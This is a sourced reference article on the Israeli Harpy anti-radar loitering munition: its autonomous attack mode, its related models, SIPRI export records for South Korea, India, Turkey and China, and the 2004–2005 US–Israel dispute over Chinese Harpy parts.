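# Exports of the Israeli Harpy anti-radar drone: China, South Korea, India, Turkey and the Chinese copies

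## What the Harpy is and how its sales are known

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and destroys itself. It attacks radars, especially those of air-defence systems. Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI, renamed Israel Aerospace Industries in 2006) first tested it in 1989 and sold it from the 1990s on to at least South Korea, India, Turkey and China. The Chinese sale led to a dispute between the United States and Israel in 2004 and 2005, and China later showed its own weapon, the ASN-301, which closely resembles the Harpy. The Harpy often comes up in debates about autonomous weapons because it attacks without human approval after launch and has been in service for decades.

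Israel drew the idea for the Harpy from its 1982 war in Lebanon, where its forces suppressed air defences with radar-homing missiles and decoy drones, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some accounts also trace the design to an earlier South African drone. Germany, Britain and the United States started similar projects but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical trouble. SIPRI also names controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. The cancellations let Israel dominate the export market for this kind of weapon.

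### How an attack works

The most detailed public description of the Harpy is *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which the aviation news site The Aviationist prepared with IAI's help. It deals mainly with the current version, but older descriptions give the same basic sequence.

The crew programs the Harpy on the ground while it is in its canister, which usually sits on a truck well away from the enemy's defences. A rocket booster pushes it out, the wings unfold, and a piston engine driving a rear propeller takes over. The Harpy then flies itself to a loitering area the crew has set in advance.

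The Harpy circles over an area while its anti-radiation seeker, a sensor that detects radar transmissions and steers the weapon towards their source, picks up signals. The onboard computer compares these with a stored library of known air-defence radars, and the Harpy dives when one matches. It can dive vertically, which IAI advertises as an advantage because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead. Crews can also launch several Harpys to cover one area without overlapping, according to Military Periscope's weapons database entry *Harpy lethal UAV*.

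*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), citing IAI's material, reports that the Harpy automatically breaks off its dive and goes back to circling if the radar stops transmitting. Switching off gives the radar crew only limited protection, because the radar cannot direct missiles while it is off and the Harpy can wait for hours. *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, on the trade site Defense Update, contrasts this with HARM, an American anti-radar missile whose speed, range and direction of approach defenders can predict.

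A Harpy that finds no target cannot be recovered, because IAI left out landing gear and parachutes to save weight and cost. Only test prototypes had a simple undercarriage. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target. Crews can program the newer Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or to ditch in a chosen area.

### Why analysts call it autonomous

Before launch, people choose the area, the route, the types of radar that count as targets and, at least in newer versions, an order of priority among them. They do not choose the particular radar that the Harpy will hit, and they may not know that it exists. IAI advertises on its current product page that crews can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on where the target is.

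Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets that no human has specifically decided to engage. An ordinary homing missile also steers itself, and often nobody can recall it, but a person chose its target or group of targets before firing. They class the Harpy as autonomous, with the human "out of the loop", meaning that nobody can monitor the attack and stop it. The Harpy also fits the US Defense Department's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Watts quoted this wording to a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

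Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more advanced than a homing missile's, but the munition can search for longer and over a wider area. By their figures, the HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so firing it makes sense only against a radar that somebody has already found, while a Harpy has hours to search. They also avoid the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, because it raises questions about machine intelligence and free will that do not arise with a radar library.

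The label does not show how armies actually use the Harpy. A commander could send one against a single radar that scouts had already located, and the human role would then be similar to that in firing a homing missile. Watts and Bode warn that outsiders do not know the rules of engagement for such weapons, or whether armies have fielded every automated feature that manufacturers advertise. In a companion report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), they say only that the Harpy "is often described" as an autonomous weapon system, and contrast it with the many loitering munitions whose operators trigger the attack themselves.

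### Four weapons with similar names

IAI sells or has sold four related weapons, and reports often mix them up. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it sold the original Harpy to South Korea, India, Turkey and China.

| Model | First tested or shown | Finds targets with | Human role in the attack | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1989 | Anti-radiation seeker | None after launch | About 6 hours |
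| Harop | 2009 | Electro-optical sensor | Operator approves or aborts | 9 hours |
| Harpy NG | 2016 | Anti-radiation seeker covering more frequencies | None after launch, according to IAI | 9 hours |
| Mini Harpy | 2019 | Both | Operator can abort at any stage | 1 to 2 hours |

The Harop is the weapon most often confused with the Harpy, and some writers call it the "Harpy 2". It carries an electro-optical sensor, a visible-light or infrared camera, so it can find a target that is not transmitting. Its operator watches the video over a datalink with a range of about 200 km, picks the target and can call off the dive. The warhead weighs about 15 kg. Azerbaijan used the Harop, not the Harpy, against Armenian forces in 2016. India and Turkey have bought both weapons, so a news report about "Israeli suicide drones" there could refer to either one.

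Sources also disagree on how autonomous the Harop is. In 2017 SIPRI counted it among only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets on their own, and said both the Harop and the Harpy NG had one mode with an operator and one without. The Aviationist says the Harop has a camera and an operator in place of a radar seeker and autonomous guidance. The maker's brochure, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), lists only a camera seeker and attacks under human control. The brochure is probably the better guide, at least for the version now on sale, because without a radar seeker the Harop has no obvious way to home in on a transmission by itself.

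The Harpy NG ("New Generation") has the Harop's airframe and a seeker that covers 0.8 to 18 GHz, where the original Harpy's seeker started at 2 GHz. IAI has since dropped the suffix, and its *HARPY* (2025) advertises a "fully autonomous" weapon with "longer range and extended loitering capability" under the old name. A 2025 specification and a 1999 news story can therefore use "the Harpy" for different aircraft.

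The Mini Harpy is much smaller than the Harpy, has an electric motor and combines the two kinds of seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) gives a weight of 50 kg, a 7 kg warhead and one hour in the air. When IAI unveiled the drone, it announced 45 kg, about 8 kg and two hours. The Mini Harpy does not appear in the record of the four sales.

Published figures for the original Harpy are inconsistent. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) gives a weight of 130 kg, a 23 kg warhead, a top speed of 185 km/h and an endurance of six hours, while other sources put the warhead at 32 kg. The StrategyPage article also says the Harpy has video cameras that let an operator guide it to a silent target, which sounds like the Harop. The claim may have some basis, since Watts and Bode record that IAI later developed a datalink for the Harpy so that an operator could designate targets remotely, but this doesn't confirm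 that it had cameras. Their entry lists a weight of 114 kg and an endurance of nine hours, but the endurance figure comes from IAI's product page and probably belongs to the Harpy NG.

Sources disagree most about the Harpy's range. Watts and Bode give 200 km, again from IAI, while Scharre and Horowitz give a maximum of 500 km, and neither source defines "range". At 185 km/h, the Harpy would cover 500 km in 2.7 hours and about 1,100 km in six hours, so neither figure looks like the full distance it can fly before its fuel runs out. The 200 km might be how far it can fly to a loitering area and still have fuel to circle for hours, or it might be a figure for the Harop, whose datalink reaches about that far.

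### Where the sales figures come from

Neither IAI nor the four buyers published the contracts. On its product page, IAI says only that the Harpy is "operational with several Air Forces". Outsiders know about the sales from trade magazines, officials' remarks, and the register of international arms deliveries that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles from open sources.

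The sources for the Harpy's sales overlap. Scharre and Horowitz name the same four buyers as everyone else, but their footnote for the sales cites a single page on Defense Update. Watts and Bode support their list of users with trade magazines, newspapers and think-tank papers. SIPRI's register uses the same kinds of sources. Its *Sources and methods* lists *Defense News*, *Jane's Defence Weekly*, newspapers and official publications among the most frequent. SIPRI enters a deal only after verifying reliable information that a customer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. Where sources are partial or contradict each other, which SIPRI calls common, its researchers make a cautious estimate.

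The entries below come from SIPRI's *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, in the edition covering 1995 to 2005. The brackets are SIPRI's.

| Buyer | Number ordered | Year of order | Years of delivery | Number delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 100 | 1997 | 1998–2000 | (100) |
| India | (40) | 1997 | 1999–2000 | (40) |
| Turkey | (108) | 1999 | 2001–2004 | (108) |
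| China | (50) | (1998) | 1998–99 | (50) |

The orders in SIPRI's four entries add up to 298 Harpys. Brackets mark uncertain data or SIPRI's own estimates. Only South Korea's order of 100 has no brackets, so the other 198 are uncertain or estimated, including Turkey's 108, even though that number looks exact. All four delivery totals are in brackets. China's is the only entry where SIPRI also treats the order year as uncertain, and other accounts put that sale in 1994. Only the Turkish entry gives a price, which SIPRI marks "probably".

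The edition has a heading for unknown recipients, which includes Israeli drones and guns that went to unidentified countries, but no Harpy appears there. It lists one Israeli production licence for China, for the Python-3 air-to-air missile, and none for the Harpy. SIPRI's rules exclude weapons supplied for evaluation, support equipment, repairs and transfers of technology, so the absence of such entries doesn't show whether a deal took place. A buyer could send its Harpys back to Israel for an upgrade without any change in the register.

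A remark by an IAI executive suggests much larger numbers. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that when IAI announced the Mini Harpy, Boaz Levy, then head of its missiles and space group, said the Harpy and Harop had "sold thousands of units in Israel and abroad". Levy gave no breakdown, and the figure covers two weapons, includes Israel's own purchases and comes from a sales announcement. It therefore does not contradict SIPRI's total of 298, but it is a reason to treat that total as a count of the exports SIPRI could find rather than of everything IAI exported.

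The total also comes from a single edition of SIPRI's database. SIPRI revises the database whenever new information appears about transfers as far back as 1950, so the current entries may differ from those printed for 1995 to 2005. Government declarations would be firmer evidence. One of SIPRI's regular sources is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, in which states voluntarily report their arms imports and exports each year. But SIPRI doesn't list sources for individual entries, so a reader cannot tell from them whether Israel or any of the buyers ever declared a Harpy transfer.

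## South Korea, India, Turkey and less certain buyers

### South Korea

South Korea ordered 100 Harpys in 1997. The aviation magazine Flight International put the price at about $50 million, and *Warplanes*, a StrategyPage news item (Cole, 2000), put it at $52 million. That is about half a million dollars per Harpy, including any launchers and support in the contract. *Developing Drones That Self-Destruct to Detect North Korean Radar*, a newspaper article (Yang, 2022), put the price at 60 billion won. That equals $50 million at 1,200 won to the dollar, close to the average rate in 1999, so the won and dollar figures probably describe the same contract.

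Flight International names the army as the buyer, but Yang, a military correspondent, writes that the air force set up a Harpy battalion in its 8th Fighter Wing and has had the drones in service since 1999. Yang is probably right, since the article names the unit and the air force later handled a dispute over maintenance. Flight International may have used "army" loosely for the armed forces. The English version of Yang's article says the air force deployed Harpys "in actual combat", but this is presumably a poor translation of the Korean for operational deployment.

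The Harpys were meant to attack North Korea's air-defence radars, which are densest around Pyongyang, about 260 km from the wing's base at Wonju. Yang gives the Harpy an operating radius of 400 to 500 km, and Flight International says it can circle for two hours about 400 km from its launcher. Flying there at top speed and circling for two hours would take a little over four hours, which is within the Harpy's six-hour endurance. The maximum range of 500 km given by Scharre and Horowitz is therefore probably the distance to the loitering area.

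According to Flight International, South Korea was also "on the verge" of ordering about 100 more Harpys, possibly with improved sensors for attacking targets that were not transmitting. It does not seem to have placed the order, since SIPRI's entries up to 2005 show only the first 100 and Yang mentions no second batch.

When the drones were about 20 years old, IAI asked for another 25 billion won, about $21 million at the time, to support them for ten years from 2019. That was more than two-fifths of the original price in won. Yang writes that the air force "effectively gave up on logistics support" and decided to have a replacement developed in South Korea, but Yang still described the Harpy as in use in 2022.

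In 2021 IAI signed two memoranda of understanding with Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), South Korea's main aircraft maker, but neither was an order. Under the first, signed in March, the companies would jointly offer loitering munitions to the South Korean forces, particularly the army, and link drones with crewed aircraft, according to Dominguez and Kim's *KAI and IAI sign deal to offer loitering munitions, MUM-T systems*. The companies did not say which munitions, though an earlier KAI video showed a helicopter launching drones that looked like the Mini Harpy. The second, signed later that year, was for a weapon that could watch an area for a long time and strike when necessary, according to Shephard's *IAI and KAI to jointly develop loitering munitions* (2021).

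South Korea's military began preliminary research on a replacement in March 2022, under the name "Loitering Air Defense Suppression Guided Weapon-II". Yang says it planned to ask for a weapon that performs like the "Harpy 2", with remote control and a camera for striking radars that stay switched off. This is almost certainly the Harop, which Asia Economy's *North Korea Developing Attack Drone Targeting Cheongung Radar* also calls the Harpy-2. An operator could therefore control the new weapon, unlike the existing Harpy, which attacks without human approval.

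It is not clear which drone, if any, will fill that role. Korean Air showed a candidate in 2023, the KUS-SX, which the company says will have both an anti-radiation seeker and an electro-optical sensor. A company video shows the drone attacking Soviet-designed S-125 anti-aircraft missile units (Kadidal, *ADEX 2023*, 2023). On 26 June 2026 the defence ministry announced a much larger drone programme. It includes a Korean long-range attack drone called K-LUCAS (김, *軍, 장거리 자폭무인기 'K-LUCAS' 전력화 추진*, Yonhap news agency, 2026). The ministry also wants low-cost drones quickly for several tasks, including suppressing air defences (Majumdar, *South Korea plans rapid expansion of UAV, C-UAS capabilities*).

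Some of the new weapons will come from abroad. The government's budget for the following year kept nearly all the money proposed for foreign medium-range loitering munitions, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026). None of these reports identifies a successor to the Harpy, and it is unclear whether the air force still has any working Harpys.

### India

SIPRI's only figure for India is an uncertain 40 Harpys. Flight International's report on South Korea confirms that India was a customer but gives no quantity. Each launcher holds 18 Harpys, so 40 would fill two launchers with four left over. Those four could be spares, or 40 could be a rounded estimate.

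India may also have bought Harpys a second time. Arie Egozi wrote in Flight International that "a recent deal with India" was said to include some "advanced versions" of the Harpy. Turkey had received half of its Harpys by then, and SIPRI dates the Turkish deliveries to 2001–2004, so the deal is hard to match with an order from 1997. India may have bought a further batch that SIPRI did not count, in which case it received more than 40. Egozi could also have heard late about the original contract, or about an upgrade, which SIPRI's rules would exclude. The report is weak evidence for changing the total because it gives only what the deal "is said to" include.

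According to Egozi, newer versions of the Harpy had a datalink to an operator on the ground or in an aircraft, and an electro-optical sensor beside the anti-radiation seeker. This supports StrategyPage's claim that some Harpys carried cameras. If India's "advanced versions" had both features, its operators could choose the target after launch, and the usual description of the Harpy as a weapon beyond human control would not fit all of India's stock. Egozi does not say which of the new features India received.

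Larger totals for India generally refer to the Harop. After IAI changed its name in 2006, Flight International reported that the Indian air force would buy Harops for delivery the following year, and mentioned a separate sale of Harpys "several years ago". In 2019 the defence ministry approved 54 more Harops for the air force, which already had about 110 and had renamed them P-4, according to Air Recognition's *Approval for 54 Israeli attack drones Harop for Indian Air Force*. Air Recognition also calls the Harop the "Harpy 2", so a reader could mistake the 110 for Harpys. The figure might include some Harpys if its source counted both models together, but the article presents them all as Harops.

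### The reports from May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 8 May India's defence ministry said Indian forces had attacked air-defence radars and systems in Pakistan that morning, and that it had "reliably learnt" that an air-defence system at Lahore was out of action. The statement, quoted in *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (Altman, 2025), does not name a weapon.

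The Indian news agency ANI reported that the weapons were Harpys. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops since the previous night and was collecting the debris. Asia News Network's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025) includes both accounts and connects them only with a remark that the Harop is a "later development of the Harpy". Pakistan also acknowledged that one drone got through near Lahore, wounding four soldiers and damaging some equipment, but it did not say the equipment was a radar.

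The evidence that India used the Harop is stronger than the evidence that it used the Harpy. Pakistan had a motive to exaggerate how many drones it shot down, but little obvious reason to name the wrong model, and its spokesman showed pictures of wreckage. Altman also mentions a video said to show Harop remains, but warns that claims from both sides were hard to verify. ANI's report, as quoted by Asia News Network, describes what Harpys are designed to do but offers no physical evidence that India launched any. If SIPRI's dates are right, India's original Harpys were about 25 years old by then, and South Korea had found its own hard to support after 20 years. But India could have used both models, and the wreckage Pakistan showed would not rule out a Harpy that reached its target.

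The type of target does not show whether India used the Harpy or the Harop either. The Harpy is designed to attack radars, but a Harop operator can find a radar with the drone's camera. Altman says the Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself, which conflicts with IAI's current brochure. If India used the Harops that the brochure describes, a person approved each attack.

A week later Pradhan (2025), in *Silent Wings Over Vermilion Skies*, wrote that the Indian government had not disclosed which weapons it used and that talk of loitering munitions was speculation. Pradhan lists other candidates besides the two IAI drones: the Indian Nagastra-1, the Israeli-designed SkyStriker and the Polish Warmate. But the paper's summary refers to "the use of loitering munitions, such as HARPY and Nagastra-1", as if India had confirmed it. Anyone who read only the summary could cite it as evidence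 that India had fired Harpys.

### Turkey

Turkey bought 108 Harpys and took options on more, according to the Egozi article that mentions the Indian deal. SIPRI gives the price as "probably" $76 million. That is about $700,000 each, some 40 per cent more than South Korea paid, though the contracts may have covered different equipment. Egozi's article also mentions a $57 million Turkish contract, but that went to a different Israeli company for devices to protect helicopters from missiles.

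SIPRI puts the 108 in brackets, but the number is plausible. Flight International describes a typical Harpy battery as three launchers with 18 drones each, so 108 would equip two batteries. Half the order had arrived when Egozi wrote, and the rest was due within a few months. If SIPRI's delivery years are right, the article dates from between 2001 and 2004. Egozi had no details of the features on Turkey's Harpys, so it is unclear whether they had the new datalink.

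The Turkish defence ministry later cancelled a follow-on order, and IAI refused to comment. Egozi's report of the cancellation dates from between 2000 and 2006, because IAI still had its pre-2006 name and Turkey was still waiting for an Israeli reconnaissance camera it had chosen in 2000. The report probably came after the article on the first purchase, which mentions options but no second order. It is unclear whether the cancelled order would have used those options.

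Egozi calls the change in Turkey's conditions "sudden and unexplained". The camera contract was also in danger, and a plan to buy Israeli intelligence satellites had stalled. With several unrelated purchases in trouble at once, the cause was probably broader than any fault in the Harpy. But the camera's makers had technical problems of their own, and Egozi gives no political explanation.

It is also unclear whether Turkey still has any Harpys, because SIPRI's register records deliveries but does not track what a country keeps. South Korea's experience suggests that owners depend on IAI to keep the drones working, so any that remain in Turkish storage may not be usable.

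### Azerbaijan, Morocco, Taiwan and other names

Azerbaijan is sometimes listed among the Harpy's buyers, probably because it is a confirmed user of the Harop. Pradhan names the Harop as the model Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in 2020. Altman dates a Harop strike on a bus full of soldiers to spring 2021, but it took place in 2016. Neither account shows that Azerbaijan bought the original Harpy.

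The evidence for Morocco and Taiwan is weaker. SIPRI's edition for 1995 to 2005 has no Harpy entry for either. Reports of a sale to Taiwan may stem from Taiwan's own anti-radar drone, the Chien Hsiang. Pradhan mentions Taiwan only as a maker of similar weapons. Neither belongs on a list of known buyers without a contract, a delivery or an official statement. A later Moroccan purchase of another IAI model would not show that Morocco bought the Harpy.

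In 2023 Estonia ordered a newer IAI weapon, a long-range loitering munition, for more than €100 million, according to Fiorenza's *Estonia orders long-range loitering munitions from IAI*. IAI illustrated its announcement with pictures of the Harop and Mini Harpy.

In November 2023 IAI announced orders worth $145 million for long-range loitering munitions from two countries that it did not name. Its statement, reproduced in Deagel's *Two Undisclosed Countries Order Long Range Loitering Munitions from IAI*, lists the Harpy NG, Harop and Mini Harpy as members of the product family. Either country could have bought the Harpy NG, the current version of the Harpy, without appearing on any public list of its users.

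### The American agreement of June 2026

In June 2026 Palladyne AI, a US defence technology company, gained the US rights to IAI's Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy, according to *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* (Singsit, 2026). Palladyne will adapt the weapons to American requirements, make components in the United States, assemble the systems and market them to the Defense Department, which the US government now calls the Department of War. IAI will supply engineering support and key subsystems, so production will still depend partly on Israel. The Harpy on offer is presumably the current version, formerly called the Harpy NG.

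The Jerusalem Post's *IAI, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop UAVs* says Azerbaijan and India have recently used "the systems", but does not specify which system each country used. Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, said people at the Pentagon already knew the weapons. He distinguished them from Iran's cheap Shahed attack drone, calling the Israeli design "a fairly exquisite piece of machinery".

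American interest in the Harpy may go back much further. Cole wrote in 2000 that the US Air Force had wanted to use Harpys in the 1999 Kosovo war, but that the weapon's range and warhead made it a cruise missile under a treaty with the Soviet Union. Cole dates the treaty to the early 1980s but presumably means the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. He gives no source for the claim, which is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's account that the air force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control. The United States left the treaty in 2019, so it would not prevent a purchase now. IAI and Palladyne announced no American order with their agreement.

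## China: the sale and the dispute with the United States

China bought its Harpys in the 1990s, but published accounts differ on the year, the number and the price. In 2004 China sent parts back to Israel, which set off the dispute with the United States. Accounts also differ on what became of those parts.

### The original contract

*The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005), by Shichor, an Israeli specialist on China, gives the fullest account. A report by the news agency UPI, republished by DefenceTalk as *Israel's China-U.S. weapons dilemma* (2004), gives a smaller number. Flight International and SIPRI give other details.

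| Account | Date of sale | Number | Price | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPI, December 2004 | 1990s | "A few tens" | Not given | One unnamed source |
| Flight International, January 2005 | 1994 | Undisclosed | Not given | US sources |
| Shichor, May 2005 | Negotiated in the mid-1990s, sold by 1999 | About 100 | $55–70 million | "Reportedly" |
| SIPRI | Ordered 1998, delivered 1998–99 | 50 | Not given | None for this entry |

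The common claim that China paid about $55 million in 1994 seems to combine Flight International's date with the low end of Shichor's price range. Middle East News Line's *US Presses Israel to Cancel Chinese Projects* (December 2004) also points to 1994, citing officials who said the contract was a decade old.

The dates are easier to reconcile than the numbers. China could have signed in 1994 and received the drones in 1998 and 1999, though SIPRI's order year is uncertain. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron 2013), a journal article on Israeli technology exports, dates the sale to the late 1990s, which may refer to the deliveries.

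The figure of 100 comes from Shichor. Kumaraswamy's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties?* (2006) cites Shichor for it, so it is not separate evidence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* (2005), published a few weeks after Shichor's article, mentions "as many as 100" without giving a source. "Several dozen" comes from *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal*, a January 2005 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. The article credits UPI, so "several dozen" is a paraphrase of "a few tens". A blog post by Vivekanand (2005) gives "more than 40".

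South Korea paid about $0.5 million per Harpy and Turkey about $0.7 million. Shichor's figures for China, 100 Harpys for $55–70 million, give a similar price of $0.55–0.7 million each. If China paid that total for only 50, each one cost $1.1–1.4 million, about twice what the other buyers paid. This supports the figure of 100, but only if the total is right, and Shichor is the earliest source for both the total and the number. Fifty Harpys at the Korean and Turkish prices would have cost $25–35 million, which is just as plausible a contract. Shichor's figures are also close to South Korea's 100 for $50–52 million, so somebody may have confused the two sales, although IAI could have charged both customers about the same.

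China probably received between 40 and 100 Harpys by 1999, under a contract from the mid-1990s. The size of a battery, 54 Harpys, doesn't help to decide between 50 and 100, since 50 is about one battery and 100 is about two.

### The reported $100 million order

Flight International also reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for "a large number" of Harpys of the latest version, which had a datalink and camera. The report is undated, but its number in the magazine's online archive suggests it was published around autumn 2002. At the prices South Korea and Turkey paid, $100 million would buy about 140 to 200 Harpys, or fewer if the new version cost more.

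There is no sign that China received them. SIPRI lists no second Chinese order up to 2005. Flight International's January 2005 article mentions the 1994 purchase and a 2003 contract to upgrade those drones, but no $100 million order. It also describes the version with the datalink and camera as still to come, but this is weak evidence because the wording closely follows the magazine's report from about late 2000, when IAI was developing the new version.

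The report of a $100 million deal may describe an order that China signed and Israel never filled, since Israel suspended arms negotiations with China in January 2003, probably only months after the report. It could also be a garbled early account of the upgrade contract, but this is slightly less likely because $100 million is a lot to spend on upgrading drones that had cost $55–70 million new.

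### The Phalcon precedent

The Harpy dispute followed a larger one over the Phalcon, an Israeli airborne radar that can track many aircraft and ships at once. In 1996 Israel agreed to fit it to four Russian-supplied aircraft for China for about $1 billion. Israel told the United States that June, according to the Arms Control Association, but American opposition became public only in 1999. The US government feared the radar would help tip the military balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China. The Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* reported that the State Department had no reason to think the radar contained American-controlled technology, and that US law therefore could not prohibit the sale.

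Washington instead used Israel's dependence on American support. Evron writes that it implicitly threatened to cut military aid. Prime Minister Ehud Barak had led China's president, Jiang Zemin, to expect the radar, but stopped the sale in July 2000 while seeking American support in talks with the Palestinians. His successor, Ariel Sharon, told Jiang a year later that Israel would not reconsider, according to the Arms Control Association (2001). In 2002 Israel agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation.

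After the Phalcon affair, the two governments set up consultations on Israeli arms exports to China. Israel also promised "not to harm any American interests", as Amos Yaron, director general of its defence ministry, later put it. This was much broader than a promise not to export American components, and it covered the Harpy, which contained none.

### What Washington knew, and when

Accounts differ on whether Israel told the United States about the original Harpy sale. According to Shichor, Israel reported it and Washington was upset but did not explicitly object. Defence sources in Washington told Globes that the US had consented, though one said it did so reluctantly. But Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, reportedly told associates that Israel had neither reported the sale nor obtained approval. Feith took office in 2001, under a new president, so Israel may have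 told officials who had since left. None of these accounts cites a document.

The sale became public in July 2002. *China deploys drones from Israel* (Gertz 2002), a Washington Times article, reported that US intelligence had spotted several Harpys with Chinese forces exercising in southern Fujian, opposite Taiwan. One official said the Chinese had moved them close to the coast. At least 100,000 troops had deployed for exercises in the area. The article's technical details are unreliable, since it says Israel first used the Harpy in the 1973 war, 16 years before IAI first tested it. That doesn't discredit the sighting, which came from unnamed defence officials. IAI declined to say whether it had sold China the drone.

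In January 2003 Israel suspended all negotiations on arms exports to China at the United States' request. Later that year, according to Shichor, it agreed to replenish China's stock of Harpy spare parts and told Washington. In March 2004 the Pentagon asked Yaron whether Israel had sold China more of the drones. Yaron replied that Israel had supplied spare parts in 2002, and that he had blocked delivery of seven more kits that China requested in 2004, according to an Israeli newspaper report that UPI summarised.

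Harpy components from China probably reached Israel that August. Some reports refer to whole drones, but Shichor writes that China still had most if not all of its Harpys.

The dispute became public on 15 December 2004, when Israeli television reported that the Pentagon wanted Yaron dismissed. The next day, the chairman of the Israeli parliament's defence committee acknowledged tensions, according to Dawn's *Israel-China arms deal worries US* (2004). The Pentagon denied asking for Yaron's dismissal. A week later, the newspaper Haaretz reported that the US had told Israel not to return the drones, although they already belonged to China. The US embassy summarised the story in a cable that appears in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

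The European Union was considering ending its own arms embargo on China, and one US official told Middle East News Line that pressure on Israel would deter the Europeans from selling arms to China. According to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*, European governments had reportedly objected to Israel's arms sales to China, and American officials assured them that Israel would get no special treatment.

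### Overhaul or upgrade?

Israel said publicly that China was getting spare parts. Globes (2004) reported that Yaron told the parliamentary committee on 29 December that the talks concerned replacement parts "and no more than that", and that Israel had broken no American law. He refused to give details, and several members walked out. An unnamed Israeli analyst told Globes that the parts were few, small and unimportant, and blamed the crisis on a personal quarrel between Yaron and Feith. Feith later said that the dispute was about policy.

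The Pentagon believed Israel was giving the drones new capabilities. The Pentagon had approved repairs but not an upgrade, according to Dawn's *China condemns US pressure over drones* (2004). American officials particularly feared sensors that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off. They may have meant a camera like the one on the newer Harpy, which would have let China threaten Taiwanese radars even when they were switched off to avoid detection.

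It is unclear how new this ability would have been. Flight International had already written that the Harpy could attack targets that had switched off, but did not explain how. According to IAI's material, the drone breaks off its dive when the signal stops. Shichor writes that IAI developed the feared technology after the Chinese sale and put it in a model "reportedly sold to Taiwan", but no contract or delivery to Taiwan is known.

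Israel and the US also disagreed about whether the drones contained American technology. Israeli officials said they contained none. The US argued that Israel had upgraded them with new technology that the two countries had shared, according to Flight Daily News. Both could be right if the original Harpy had no American technology but the new parts did.

Israeli officials gave reasons to doubt the spare-parts account. One told UPI that the old agreement with China covered both maintenance and upgrading, and that Israel was following it. In March 2005 the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, spoke publicly about "the fate of the upgrade", as quoted in Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005). Israel had therefore probably agreed to some kind of upgrade. It is uncertain what the upgrade would have added, because the reports about sensors describe what American officials feared rather than what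 the contract contained.

If the work was an upgrade, the legal argument depended on its date. Israel considered it part of a 1990s deal that predated the understandings that followed the Phalcon affair. Washington considered it a new transaction that Israel should have reported and that needed American approval.

### Sanctions and the August 2005 agreement

In April 2005 the Pentagon stopped sharing some information with Israel about the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft the United States was developing with several other countries. Haaretz reported in June that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had approved sanctions that were already some months old. It added that Washington wanted details of more than 60 Israeli deals with China and that Pentagon officials were not answering Israeli phone calls. SpaceDaily reported that Israel's defence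 ministry would neither confirm nor deny the story. *Israel and China*, an opinion article in The National Interest, adds that the US suspended help with the Arrow 2 anti-missile system and a laser weapon, and held back night-vision equipment.

In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying from any company that transferred arms to China. The bill threatened Israel's defence industry as a whole. In July Mofaz cancelled a trip to the United States after the Americans demanded a written apology, according to Kumaraswamy.

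Rumsfeld and Mofaz signed a classified memorandum of understanding on 12 August, and their ministries announced it on 16 August. The joint statement, printed in full in the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), mentions neither China nor the Harpy. It says only that the agreement should "remedy problems of the past" in technology security and begin to restore confidence. Yaron left his post around the same time. Kumaraswamy says he resigned over the affair, while The Forward says he retired.

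Accounts differ on how much control the United States gained. Pentagon spokesmen said that the memorandum gave it no veto, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* (2005) reports that Israel agreed to consult closely but did not promise to seek approval or give advance notice. Evron, writing eight years later, describes a memorandum that required American approval for any export to China of defence or dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and reports that some Israeli deals fell through while companies waited for that approval. The memorandum's text is classified, but the United States seems to have had something close to a veto in practice.

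### Did the parts go back to China?

The claim that Israel returned the drones without upgrading them seems to come from *Return of the Red Card*, an article published on 23 May 2005 by the political analysis group PINR. The article attributes the claim to one senior Chinese official. Globes repeated the story two days later and said that Washington had dropped its demand for confiscation. Globes also had an Israeli source, who confirmed only "the general direction".

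Later reports, however, suggest that Israel did not return the components. On 26 June Haaretz reported that Israel would keep them under the proposed memorandum and expected to pay compensation. After the August agreement, an outside expert told the Arms Control Association that ending the Harpy deal would be a first step, and that Israel was still negotiating the compensation. Segev (2018), in *Sino-Israeli Security Relations*, also writes that the United States prevented the return, but dates this to 2004, when the matter was still unresolved.

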